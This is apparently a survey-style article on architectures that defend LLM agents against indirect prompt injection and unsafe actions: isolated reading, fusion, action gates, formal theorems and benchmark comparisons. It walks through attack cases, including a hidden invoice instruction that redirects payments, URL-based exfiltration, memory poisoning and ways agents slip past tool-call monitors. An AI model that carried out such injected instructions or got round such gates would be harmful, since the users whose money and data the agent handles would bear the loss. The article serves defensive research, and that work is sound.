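# Separating interpretation, fusion and action gating in LLM agents: the designs and the evidence on unsafe actions

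## How an agent is led into unsafe actions, and the three stages meant to prevent it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. An LLM agent joins such a model to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, open a web page, run code or move money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent by its loop. The agent receives a goal from a person and splits it into steps. It then calls a tool, reads the result and revises its plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the agent much less often than it acts, so a mistake that a chatbot user would notice on the screen can cause a mistaken bank transfer before anyone sees it.

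Building the loop takes little code. The developer tells the model that it can request a tool by writing a line in a set format, such as the word "action" followed by the name of a function and its arguments. Ordinary software scans the model's output for that format, runs the function and pastes the result into the text the model reads next. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) mentions a homemade version in a few dozen lines of Python.

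The agent is vulnerable because text from different sources is pasted into a single input. After a few rounds, that input contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every email and page the agent has opened. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently and can keep them apart. A language model doesn't separate them. It computes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

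A sentence in an email can therefore steer the model just as a sentence from the user can. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. Security engineers have long called the victim of such an attack a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority. David C thinks LLMs are inherently confusable and that the problem may never be fully solved. The resulting advice is to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, rather than rely on keeping bad text away from the model.

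*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It assumes that the user is honest and the software is sound, but that anyone could have written the data, such as a hotel review or an email. *Untrusted input* is therefore any content whose author has no authority to direct the agent. An attacker who controls some of this input succeeds if the agent calls a tool the user never wanted, or calls the right tool with arguments the attacker chose.

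Unsafe actions can also happen without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy. For example, a model might misread a decimal point.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to pay the invoice that Harlow Paper emailed this morning. The assistant can search the inbox, read attachments and make transfers. The invoice is for £1,200, but an attacker who got into the supplier's mailbox has added an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white page, to send the money to a different account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes this attack and adds that employees cannot reliably check the details of every invoice when there are many.

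In the ordinary loop, the assistant finds the email and opens the attachment, which adds the hidden line to everything else in its context. Its next output may be a request for a transfer to the attacker. The software runs the request because it is well formed and calls a tool the assistant is allowed to use.

An assistant that ignores the invoice's contents cannot pay the bill, because the office manager named the action but left the amount and the account for the assistant to find in the document. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. Some give the action and all its details. Others, like the invoice request, give the action and leave the details to the content. A third kind leaves even the choice of action to the content, as when a user tells an agent to do whatever an email requires, and attacks succeed far more often against this third kind. People delegate because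 they do not want to spell everything out, so a useful assistant has to rely partly on text it cannot trust. The designs differ in how much they let the assistant take from that text, and in what form.

### Reading, combining, checking

*Separated interpretation* means reading each untrusted input in its own model call, which has no tools and no view of the other inputs. For the invoice, the system opens a fresh call that receives only the document and must return two fields, the payee and the amount. The hidden line may take over this call completely, and Willison advises expecting such a model to go rogue at any moment. But a hijacked call can only fill in the two fields wrongly, because it has no tools for sending money or opening other emails. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges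 should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails an invoice has no right to make transfers from the firm's account, so the model that reads the invoice shouldn't have that right either.

Isolation does not make the fields more accurate. If the reader returns £12,000 instead of £1,200, because of an injection or an ordinary error, the isolated call outputs the wrong number in the same form as a correct one.

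*Fusion* combines separately read results through a restricted function, such as a vote, a typed field or a veto rule. In the example, a few lines of ordinary code check that the amount is a number and that the payee matches one entry on the user's own supplier list. The code then takes the account number from that list and ignores any in the invoice. This defeats the hidden line, because the attacker's account number can't reach the payment. It also stops instructions from being passed on, because a field that accepts only a number can't hold a sentence.

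Fusion can let through a value that has the right type but is wrong, such as an incorrect amount of £12,000. It can also let through an invoice in Harlow Paper's name for paper that nobody ordered, because the invoice matches the supplier list. The stage relies on that list being correct. If the agent updates the list from incoming emails, an attacker can add false details by email, and fusion will then accept them.

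An *action gate* is a check that every proposed action must pass before it runs. Here the proposal is a payee, an account and an amount, and the gate might require that the account is on the list, that the amount matches a purchase order or falls under a limit, and that nobody has paid this invoice number before. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the work into proposing, deciding and executing. The model writes a structured proposal from a finite vocabulary of actions, a checker with no LLM in it returns "allow" or "deny", and trusted software turns an allowed proposal into a real tool call. The checker is a *policy gate*, which applies explicit rules in code. Other systems give the decision to a *guardian model*, which judges another model's inputs or proposed actions and can block them. A guardian can weigh circumstances the rules don't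 cover, but an attacker may be able to fool it because it is also a language model.

A purchase-order rule lets the gate catch the £12,000 error, but if the only rule is a limit of, say, £2,000, a payment of £1,900 goes through. A policy gate guarantees that an action the rules deny will not run, but not that an allowed action is a good idea. If Harlow Paper is itself dishonest and bills £1,350 for £1,200 worth of paper, all three stages may work as designed and the firm still loses £150. This is a *permitted-action attack*, which works through actions the rules allow.

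A gate also depends on the integrity of the records it checks. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which tested a gate for agents that manage computer networks, explicitly assumes that the attacker can write anything in a support ticket, including a fake approval, but cannot alter the real approval record. If the attacker could alter that record, the gate could not tell a valid approval from a forged one.

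Separated interpretation, fusion and action gating come from literatures that developed mostly apart, and they are not parts of one standard system. Isolated reading comes from work on prompt injection. Fusion draws partly on distributed computing, where engineers have long combined many partial results. Gates come from access control, which is decades older than LLMs; Shayoni and colleagues cite role-based permissions and "zero trust" networks as their models. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes four roles (a planner, a policy gate, an executor with privileges, and an auditor who reviews the log), none of which is an isolated reader. A good result for that architecture would be evidence about gates but not about isolated reading, and results for nearly every system in this area need to be interpreted with the same care.

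### The dual-LLM pattern and its relatives

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, says more bluntly that anyone who can get their text in front of a model should be assumed to control all of its output, including tool calls.

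The *dual-LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in April 2023, uses two models and a piece of ordinary software, the controller. The privileged model plans and has tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has none. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email and assigns it to a variable, VAR1.
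3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name. The privileged model sees the name and never the text.
4. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
5. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
6. The privileged model requests that the user see VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the screen.

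Willison allows one exception to the rule that untrusted text never reaches the planner. If the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. A typed field in a fusion function extends this idea.

Willison calls the solution "pretty bad". It makes the software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks raw text to the privileged model defeats the protection. The summary on the screen may also manipulate the user directly, for example by urging them to paste a block of encoded private data into a website.

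An injection can also redirect the payment without changing the privileged model's plan. The model could follow the office manager's intended plan, storing the account number from the invoice as VAR2 and requesting a transfer to VAR2, and still send the money to the attacker's account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same weakness in an email assistant. A quarantined model that drafts a reply can hide sensitive data in the draft, or new injections for whoever reads it next, and the planner will send the draft without seeing it. CaMeL, a later Google DeepMind system that Willison credits with addressing a flaw in the original proposal, also checks the data that goes into and out of each step.

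The *map-reduce pattern* is a special case for many documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. Without the pattern, one malicious file could instruct the agent to read other files and send their contents to the attacker. In the "map" step, a separate, isolated model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The "reduce" step collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself classed as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a real invoice.

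To be safe, the reduce step can work without an LLM, using an operation that tolerates tampering with individual inputs. It can also use an LLM with tools if a strict filter, such as a pattern that accepts only a number, admits only safe outputs from the map step. In the invoice case, the model that writes the email must presumably also attach the matching files without reading their text, or the injection would reach that model instead.

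The other four patterns cut the connection between text and action at different points:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so an injection can change the body of an email but cannot add a new call.
- In code-then-execute, which CaMeL follows, the model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, and software then runs the program on the untrusted data.
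- In context-minimisation, the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer, so an injection in the prompt cannot shape that answer.

All six make the agent less general, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present as the trade-off for security. They doubt that an agent for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Even a restricted agent can act in ways its designer didn't expect. In one of their cases, an assistant commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, but an injection could still use them to put sensitive files on a public drive.

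### What the studies count

Four measures recur in the experiments. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The *unsafe action rate* is the share of unsafe test tasks in which the agent executes the unsafe action, whether or not an injection caused it. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. *Over-defence* means blocking actions, or ignoring content, that the user's task needs.

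A test of the invoice assistant could use 300 invoices. A hundred would be ordinary, and a hundred would carry an injection with the attacker's account number. The other hundred would be dangerous to pay because of an honest mistake, either a duplicate or a misplaced decimal point. The tester would run the set twice, once with no gate and once with a gate that compares account numbers with the supplier list.

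| | No gate | Account-number gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices paid correctly | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Injected invoices that send money to the attacker | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Dangerous but honest invoices paid | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Utility | 90% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 0% |
| Unsafe action rate | 30% (60 of 200) | 10% (20 of 200) |

The gate has stopped every attack, but a tenth of the unsafe tasks still end badly because a duplicate invoice from a real supplier has the right account number. The gate has also blocked 20 ordinary payments, for example to suppliers whose new bank details weren't on the list yet, which is an over-defence rate of 20 percent. Testers often measure utility with the attack present as well, because a gate that only blocks the fraudulent transfer still leaves Harlow Paper unpaid.

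Shayoni and colleagues show how far the measures can diverge. They tested three small open models on network-management scenarios. With no defence, the agents took unsafe actions in 82.5 percent of 240 attack cases. Banning the configuration-change tool reduced this to 5 percent but also blocked every approved change in the test. A gate that checked the approval record allowed all the approved changes, and the agents took no unsafe actions in the attack cases. Without the approved changes in the test set, the ban would have looked nearly as good as the gate.

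*AURA-Eval* (2026) measures how often 20 models take unsafe actions. The lowest rate was 16.9 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while rates for open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 36.5 to 52 percent. Most of the unsafe actions came in cases where there was no safe way to fulfil the request. For an invoice assistant, such a case would be a bill that it should not pay at all. Frontier models acted unsafely in 26.8 to 40 percent of the cases with no safe option, compared with 5.4 to 7.4 percent of those with one.

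### AgentDojo, and why its scores do not line up

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has been the common test for prompt injection since 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and data. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
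|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

One of the banking tasks is close to the invoice example. The user tells the agent to pay a bill that sits in a text file, and an attacker's goal in the same setting is to get the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The standard attack places a message in something the agent will read, telling it that it must do the malicious task first. Code then checks the state of the simulated bank or inbox to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

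They also tried a simple form of isolation, in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any data and loses access to the rest. Attack success against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell to 7.5 percent. The method helps most when the user's task only involves reading and the attack requires sending something. It cannot help when the user's task already requires the tools that the attack needs, which is true of 17 percent of the cases. Paying an invoice is one such task, since the agent must have the transfer tool.

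Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for different defences. This warning applies to AgentDojo percentages from different papers, for several separate reasons.

The benchmark has changed. *SecOPD* (2026) uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases. All the added cases are in Workspace, which grew from 240 to 560, so email and calendar work now counts for much more in an average over all cases. A US government fork, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs, drops some low-quality tasks and adds a terminal. The May 2024 release of GPT-4o has an attack success rate of 47.69 percent on the original leaderboard, but 31.4 percent under the same named attack in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures are close, at 7.31 and 8.5 percent. The 16-point gap for GPT-4o appeared with no defence involved,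 which is a reason for caution when a defence is reported to improve on someone else's published figure by that much.

Researchers also run different parts of AgentDojo and define attack success differently. *SecInfer* (2025) takes two attacker goals from the Slack setting because its small model does poorly at the ordinary tasks in the other settings. It counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the attacker's tool, whereas AgentDojo requires that the attacker's goal be achieved. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses its own benchmark and defines "attack success rate" as the share of episodes that an LLM judge labels unsafe, which is closer to an unsafe action rate.

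Faults in the benchmarks have distorted some of the numbers. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrites information that the user's task needs, including the items and amounts on a bill. No agent could pay that bill correctly, however well it resisted the attack. After the researchers repaired the tasks and the scoring, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from about 61 to 72 percent with no change to the agent. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the test software forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success dropped from 73.58 to 9.25 percent.

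An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it has become less useful. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. Another allowed only 2 attacks, and the agent still completed 22 ordinary tasks. A simple filter that searches for fixed text patterns blocked every attack, but the agent then finished only 18 of 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 with no guard.

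Test results depend as much on the attacks as on the defences. Most published figures come from *static attacks*, which testers choose before they try the defence, rather than *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of it. Ma and colleagues found that static tests often make a defence look much more effective than it is. AgentDojo's tasks are also mostly short, averaging about three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026). When an LLM does part of the defending, results vary from run to run, so *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* insists that a single run is not a measurement.

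## What can be proved about checking actions before they run

A benchmark shows only how a gate performed against the attacks somebody tried. A panel advising the US Air Force made a similar point about "tiger teams", the specialists who tested computers by trying to break into them. The panel wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that if a team fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, so it had to assume that some user would write programs to seize control of it. The panel advised starting from a model of a secure system and designing the protection in, because adding it to an existing product would not work.

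A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. Security engineers trace the idea to Anderson's study. An action gate is a reference monitor for an agent's tool calls. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which describes one such gate, credits Anderson with three requirements: the monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

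With agents, the hardest requirement to meet is that the check runs on every access. *Causality Laundering* (2026) routes every tool call through a gate that is the only connection between the model and the server that runs its tools. The gate runs in a separate process, where the agent can't edit the gate's rules. But *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where software dispatches tool calls detects only the actions the agent declares. If the invoice assistant can also run scripts, for example, a script might contact the bank without calling the transfer tool. *Kairos* therefore puts the monitor at the edge of an isolated machine, where everything going in or out has to pass through it.

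When an agent types commands into a terminal, the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that runs the command in a layer separate from the real files, records the requests it makes to the operating system, and translates them into plain actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The policy then applies to those actions.

A gate that must be small enough to verify can't be a guardian model, because nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. More can be proved about a small program. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. The proofs cover only that core, not the Python code around it, the behaviour of the tools, or the people who approve actions. The gate can confirm that an approval exists and is unused, but not that the reviewer was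 right to give it.

### The Command Gate theorem

*Separation of Duties* and similar designs rely on a policy gate to hold even when the model misbehaves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* states that reliance as a theorem. Its checker, the Command Gate, has a finite set of action types, A, and an authorisation function, σ, which allows or denies an action on the basis of its parameters and the context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data. Suppose that σ is deterministic, contains no LLM and decides on every action. Then no sequence of outputs from the model can cause the system to execute an action outside A, or one for which

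σ(action, parameters, context) = deny.

The proof is short and nearly restates the theorem's conditions. Every route to a tool passes through σ, which only compares fields with rules, so persuasive text has no effect on it. The theorem is still useful because it holds however badly the model behaves. In the paper's example, hidden text in a PDF causes the model to propose emailing the user's secret login key to the attacker. The gate blocks the email because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it.

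The paper calls this an authorisation guarantee, not a behavioural one. The model may still propose the email, and a user who is allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a wrong payment that falls under the invoice assistant's limit. An attacker who can't change σ may still be able to choose the parameters that go into it, since they come from a model that has read the attacker's text.

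The alternative is to teach a model to recognise instructions that come from outsiders. According to a companion theorem, whose proof is only a sketch, if a system decides what counts as a command purely from the text, an attacker can write some text that has a probability above zero of passing as a command. This applies to guardian models that read the same text as the agent. Such filters therefore can't give the kind of guarantee that σ gives, though they may still be useful, since the probability could be one in two or one in a billion.

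The Command Gate condition that σ decides on every action is the most likely to fail, for the reasons *Kairos* and *Tether* give. Even when all the conditions hold, the protection depends on how good the rules are. The Command Gate paper says to expect gaps in them, and recommends starting with restrictive rules and extending them as testers find problems.

### Relative security

The Command Gate theorem takes the rules as given. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead asks whether an injection can make an agent reveal anything that it would not have revealed anyway. The analysis covers plan-then-execute agents with a trusted planner and a monitor that allows or denies each tool call and each read.

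The classical standard for secrecy is *noninterference*, which requires that two runs of a system with the same attacker input but different secrets look identical to the attacker. Useful agents will often fail this test. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone with the user's availability. Its replies depend on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended. A policy could specify what each task may release, which security researchers call declassification, but someone would have to write a new policy for every task.

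Dongol's solution is to let the task itself set the standard. The real agent is compared with a *reference agent* that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Each run has secrets, inputs from the attacker, and observations, which are the tool calls the attacker can see. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the difference between secrets s₁ and s₂ if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

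where Sec, Act and Obs stand for a run's secrets, attacker inputs and observations. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair, the reference agent also has a pair of runs that leak the difference between s₁ and s₂, starting from the same memory. The attacker's input must be the same in both reference runs, but it can differ from the input that worked against the real agent.

The idea comes from research on processors that guess which instructions they will need and run them early. The Spectre attacks of 2018 used such guesses to extract secrets. Researchers compared a guessing processor with one that runs instructions strictly in order. In Dongol's version, an agent that may obey an injection replaces the guessing processor.

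In the first of two examples, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, which comes from an attacker. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address that includes the account number. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives a request that differs for each possible account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it has no matching leak, and the comparison rejects the real agent as insecure. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, the model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing.

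In the other example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the injection "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. This satisfies relative security, because the attacker could have got the calendar by sending a real request. An injection that also made the agent send a password reset code would violate it, because the attacker could not have got the code with any honest email. The standard therefore measures what the attacker learns, and an agent can meet it while doing things its user never authorised.

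Relative security can also be too lenient about how much information leaks. Suppose an agent's job is to reply "yes" or "no" when someone guesses a secret number. If an injection makes the agent send the whole number, it still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers some guess would tell them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before the secrets are known. The main theorem also holds for the stricter version.

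### The fence theorem

That theorem is about the monitor in the summariser example, which withdraws tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol calls this a *fence*. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan is, and whichever text the model mistakes for an instruction, if these conditions hold:

- The fence withdraws every tool that an injection can call, at the first untrusted read.
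- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injection the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule set in advance, and doesn't decide when to obey by looking at secrets or at the monitor's answers.
- The run is finite.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get through, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the real agent has no injection to follow and behaves like the reference agent. After that read, the monitor silently denies every injected call while the reference agent waits, and then both agents take the next planned step. The attacker sees the same messages from both. Dongol generated the proofs with the help of an AI model, and Isabelle, a proof-checking program, has verified them.

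The timing of a tool lock matters because a model may obey an injection at any time after reading it. Dongol tests this with a plan that sets when the agent locks its tool for sending messages. If the agent reads the attacker's email, then a secret, and only then locks the tool, an injected message can carry the secret out just before the lock. Locking the tool between reading the email and reading the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data in memory from earlier work. Only locking it before reading the email is safe against every injection of a single call.

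An assistant that handles requests all day needs its tools back at some point. Restoring them while an old email is still in the model's context lets the model obey that email. Restoring them only when the model starts a new session with an empty context prevents this. With that rule, the theorem extends to runs that never end, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections.

The single-call condition also matters. If an injection can run a small program that changes the agent's stored values, it could copy a secret into the text of a reply the plan already includes. The fence doesn't stop this leak, because the call that sends the reply is part of the plan. A sandbox that discards the injected program's changes prevents it, provided the fence also covers reads.

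A fence can make the agent useless. The invoice assistant has to make a transfer after it reads the invoice, so a fence on transfers would stop the legitimate payment too. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same ability. As Dongol notes, a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure. A function σ that always returns "deny" likewise satisfies the Command Gate theorem. Utility therefore has to be measured separately from security.

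In practice, the weakest assumption behind the fence theorem is probably that the monitor detects every time untrusted text reaches the model. Long-term memory is an obvious case where this could fail. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the product's memory, and later conversations loaded it. In Dongol's model, the attack gets through a fence that treats memory as trusted. Treating each memory load as an untrusted read stops the attack, but the agent then loses the fenced tools whenever it loads memory.

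### Approving a tool and approving an exact call

An approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted text, which a fence forbids. How much protection remains depends heavily on what the approval covers. In Dongol's example, an agent handles emails in a loop: it reads one, gets Alice's approval for a reply, and sends the reply. If her approval means "you may send one message", the model can follow an injected instruction after she approves and send her private data to the attacker before the planned reply goes out. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor denies the reply she wanted to send.

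A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness, since whoever sends first uses it up. A limit of one message is safe only if the agent sends that message before reading anything untrusted.

Alice can instead approve the exact content of the call. An injected message can then get through only if it is identical to the reply she approved. Dongol proves that, for all injections that send messages, every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, as long as the model doesn't follow the injections forever. For the invoice assistant, this means approving a transfer of £1,200 to Harlow Paper's account rather than just "a transfer".

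A small leak remains if the attacker can measure time. Suppose an injection asks the agent to send a private value that happens to equal the approved reply. The monitor allows the injected call, so the reply arrives one step early and the attacker learns that the two are equal. That would rarely matter much, but it shows how a result can depend on what the attacker can see. The proof also assumes that Alice's approval is correct. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because people don't always read what they approve.

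### What the theory finds in dual-LLM agents, and what it leaves out

In the dual-LLM pattern, an injection can't add a tool call but can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. Dongol proves that this can leak secrets, using the example of an agent that gives the quarantined model Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it for a reply, and sends that reply. An uncorrupted reply would depend only on the email, but an injection can make the model quote the notes.

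The leak is possible because the notes and the email go into the same model call. In Dongol's model, an answer can depend only on what the query contains, so a quarantined model that received only the email could not have quoted the notes. This is a reason to read untrusted inputs separately from private data as well as from each other, but doing so does not help when the reply needs both the email and the notes.

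Another remedy is to label values with their provenance, as CaMeL does. Dongol models a monitor that refuses to send anything computed from a private value. This makes the agent secure whatever the quarantined model does, but the monitor also refuses the honest reply, so the stranger receives nothing. If the stranger can see the refused messages, for instance in an error log, the notes leak that way.

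Labels on data can also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. In Dongol's example, a plan sends "1" if the quarantined model gives one answer and "0" if it gives another. Both digits pass the label check because they are public constants, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the digit sent reveals one fact about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol doesn't model that mode.

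The theory does not cover several common kinds of agent. The largest group is agents in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes, as in the ordinary loop. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Dongol also excludes planner mistakes, systems of several agents, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The theory also leaves out models that react to the monitor's refusals, although real models often change what they try after an error message.

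Attacks that leak nothing are also excluded, such as the forged account number on the invoice, where the attacker wants money and doesn't need to learn a secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses the same model of agents and monitors to extend the comparison to integrity. Most of the agents it finds insecure allow an injected call that the reference agent could not make. This is closer to the invoice problem, but the reference agent must still have some honest way to obtain the right account number.

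### Why safe steps can add up to an unsafe whole

Most gates check one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways an agent can break a rule about its behaviour as a whole even when every action passes its check.

In the simpler case, each action is acceptable but together they exceed what the user agreed to. For example, an agent with permission to share a little of a user's calendar may share it piece by piece until it has shared too much. The researchers gave such a task to Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, and it overshared in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked whether each action fitted the purpose of the task, it still overshared in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the oversharing and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A gate can therefore catch this kind of failure if it keeps a record of what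 it has already allowed. Another open model, Gemma-4, never overshared, so how often the problem occurs depends on the model.

A violation is harder to catch when it shows up only in a comparison of two runs. For example, an assistant has to propose a meeting time and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the user is free at exactly the same times, but the busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine by itself, but together they show that the assistant's choice depended on why the user was busy. Someone who knew the pattern could work out that reason from the offer.

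Pandey and colleagues define the rule as follows. Let low(t) be the declared purpose of run t and its other public inputs, hi(t) the private context, D the part of that context which the purpose allows the agent to use, and α the part of the output that matters to the policy. For any two runs t and t′,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)),

where obs(t) is what the agent discloses. The proof that a gate can't enforce this takes only a few lines. Any single run agrees with itself, so no single run breaks the rule. A gate that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, and so it catches no violations. This holds whether the gate is a few lines of code or a very capable model.

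The researchers then showed the scheduling case to nine language models acting as judges. They used ten versions of the case and ran each three times, so every result is out of 30.

| What the judge saw | Times the judge objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The leaking pair, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges; 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless pair, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges; 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro; 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
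| An obvious injection that forwards data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the leaking pair, side by side | 30 for eight judges; 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable, because a judge that sees only one run lacks the information it needs. The last row is more informative because it shows that most of the models detect the problem once they can compare the runs, though one still often misses it.

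Real agents would also produce noisier runs than this pair. Language models pick partly at random, so an assistant might offer slot 10 one day and slot 11 the next by chance. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that such variation leaks nothing, and that an auditor would need many runs and a statistical test. They audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way over 80 scheduling episodes and found no leak. They had first reported a leak because their software was counting a word that differed between the two conditions, even though the slots offered were identical.

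That mistake suggests that the assumption most likely to fail is that D and α are specified correctly. The impossibility result holds for any choice of the two, but finding real violations requires specifying exactly which information the agent may use and which parts of its output count, and the researchers at first got this wrong on a task they had designed themselves.

Given this result, designers can compare runs, audit the agent offline, or accept some false alarms. A fence produces false alarms because it blocks honest messages along with injected ones. Designers can also change what the agent sees. If the model that proposes times receives only a list of free slots, its choice can't depend on the reasons for the busy ones. Pandey and colleagues note that this prevents the problem instead of detecting it, but it requires an extra run and gives up anything useful the agent might have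 done with the hidden information. They surveyed six published guard designs, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that none compares runs, though they judged the designs from the published papers and didn't run them.

### Whether an action is safe depends on its context

A gate needs rules about which actions are acceptable, and Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that no such rule can look at the action alone. "Delete the file with ID 13" is routine cleaning if the user asked for it, and sabotage if a web page did. They define security as a relation between an action and its context, which consists of the user's request, the history of the task, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what. An action is secure only if four things hold:

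- The user's goal is permissible and the agent is still pursuing it.
- This particular action serves that goal.
- The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source, or the action serves the user's goal anyway.
- Information flows only to places that may receive it.

The exception in the third condition is meant to let an agent follow a recipe from a website, including an instruction to bake at 350°F, without counting as the victim of an attack. It seems too broad. The second condition already requires the action to serve the user's goal, so any action that passes it automatically passes the third condition's check on sources.

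In one of Siu and colleagues' own examples, an agent ordering ingredients for dinner finds text on the recipe page telling it to use a particular payment card, and it does so. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also judge that the purchase serves the user's goal, so by their formula it would be secure. The new account number on the Harlow Paper invoice raises the same problem, since the office manager wanted the bill paid. A workable definition would have to treat the choice of account as a separate decision, with its own rule about who may make it.

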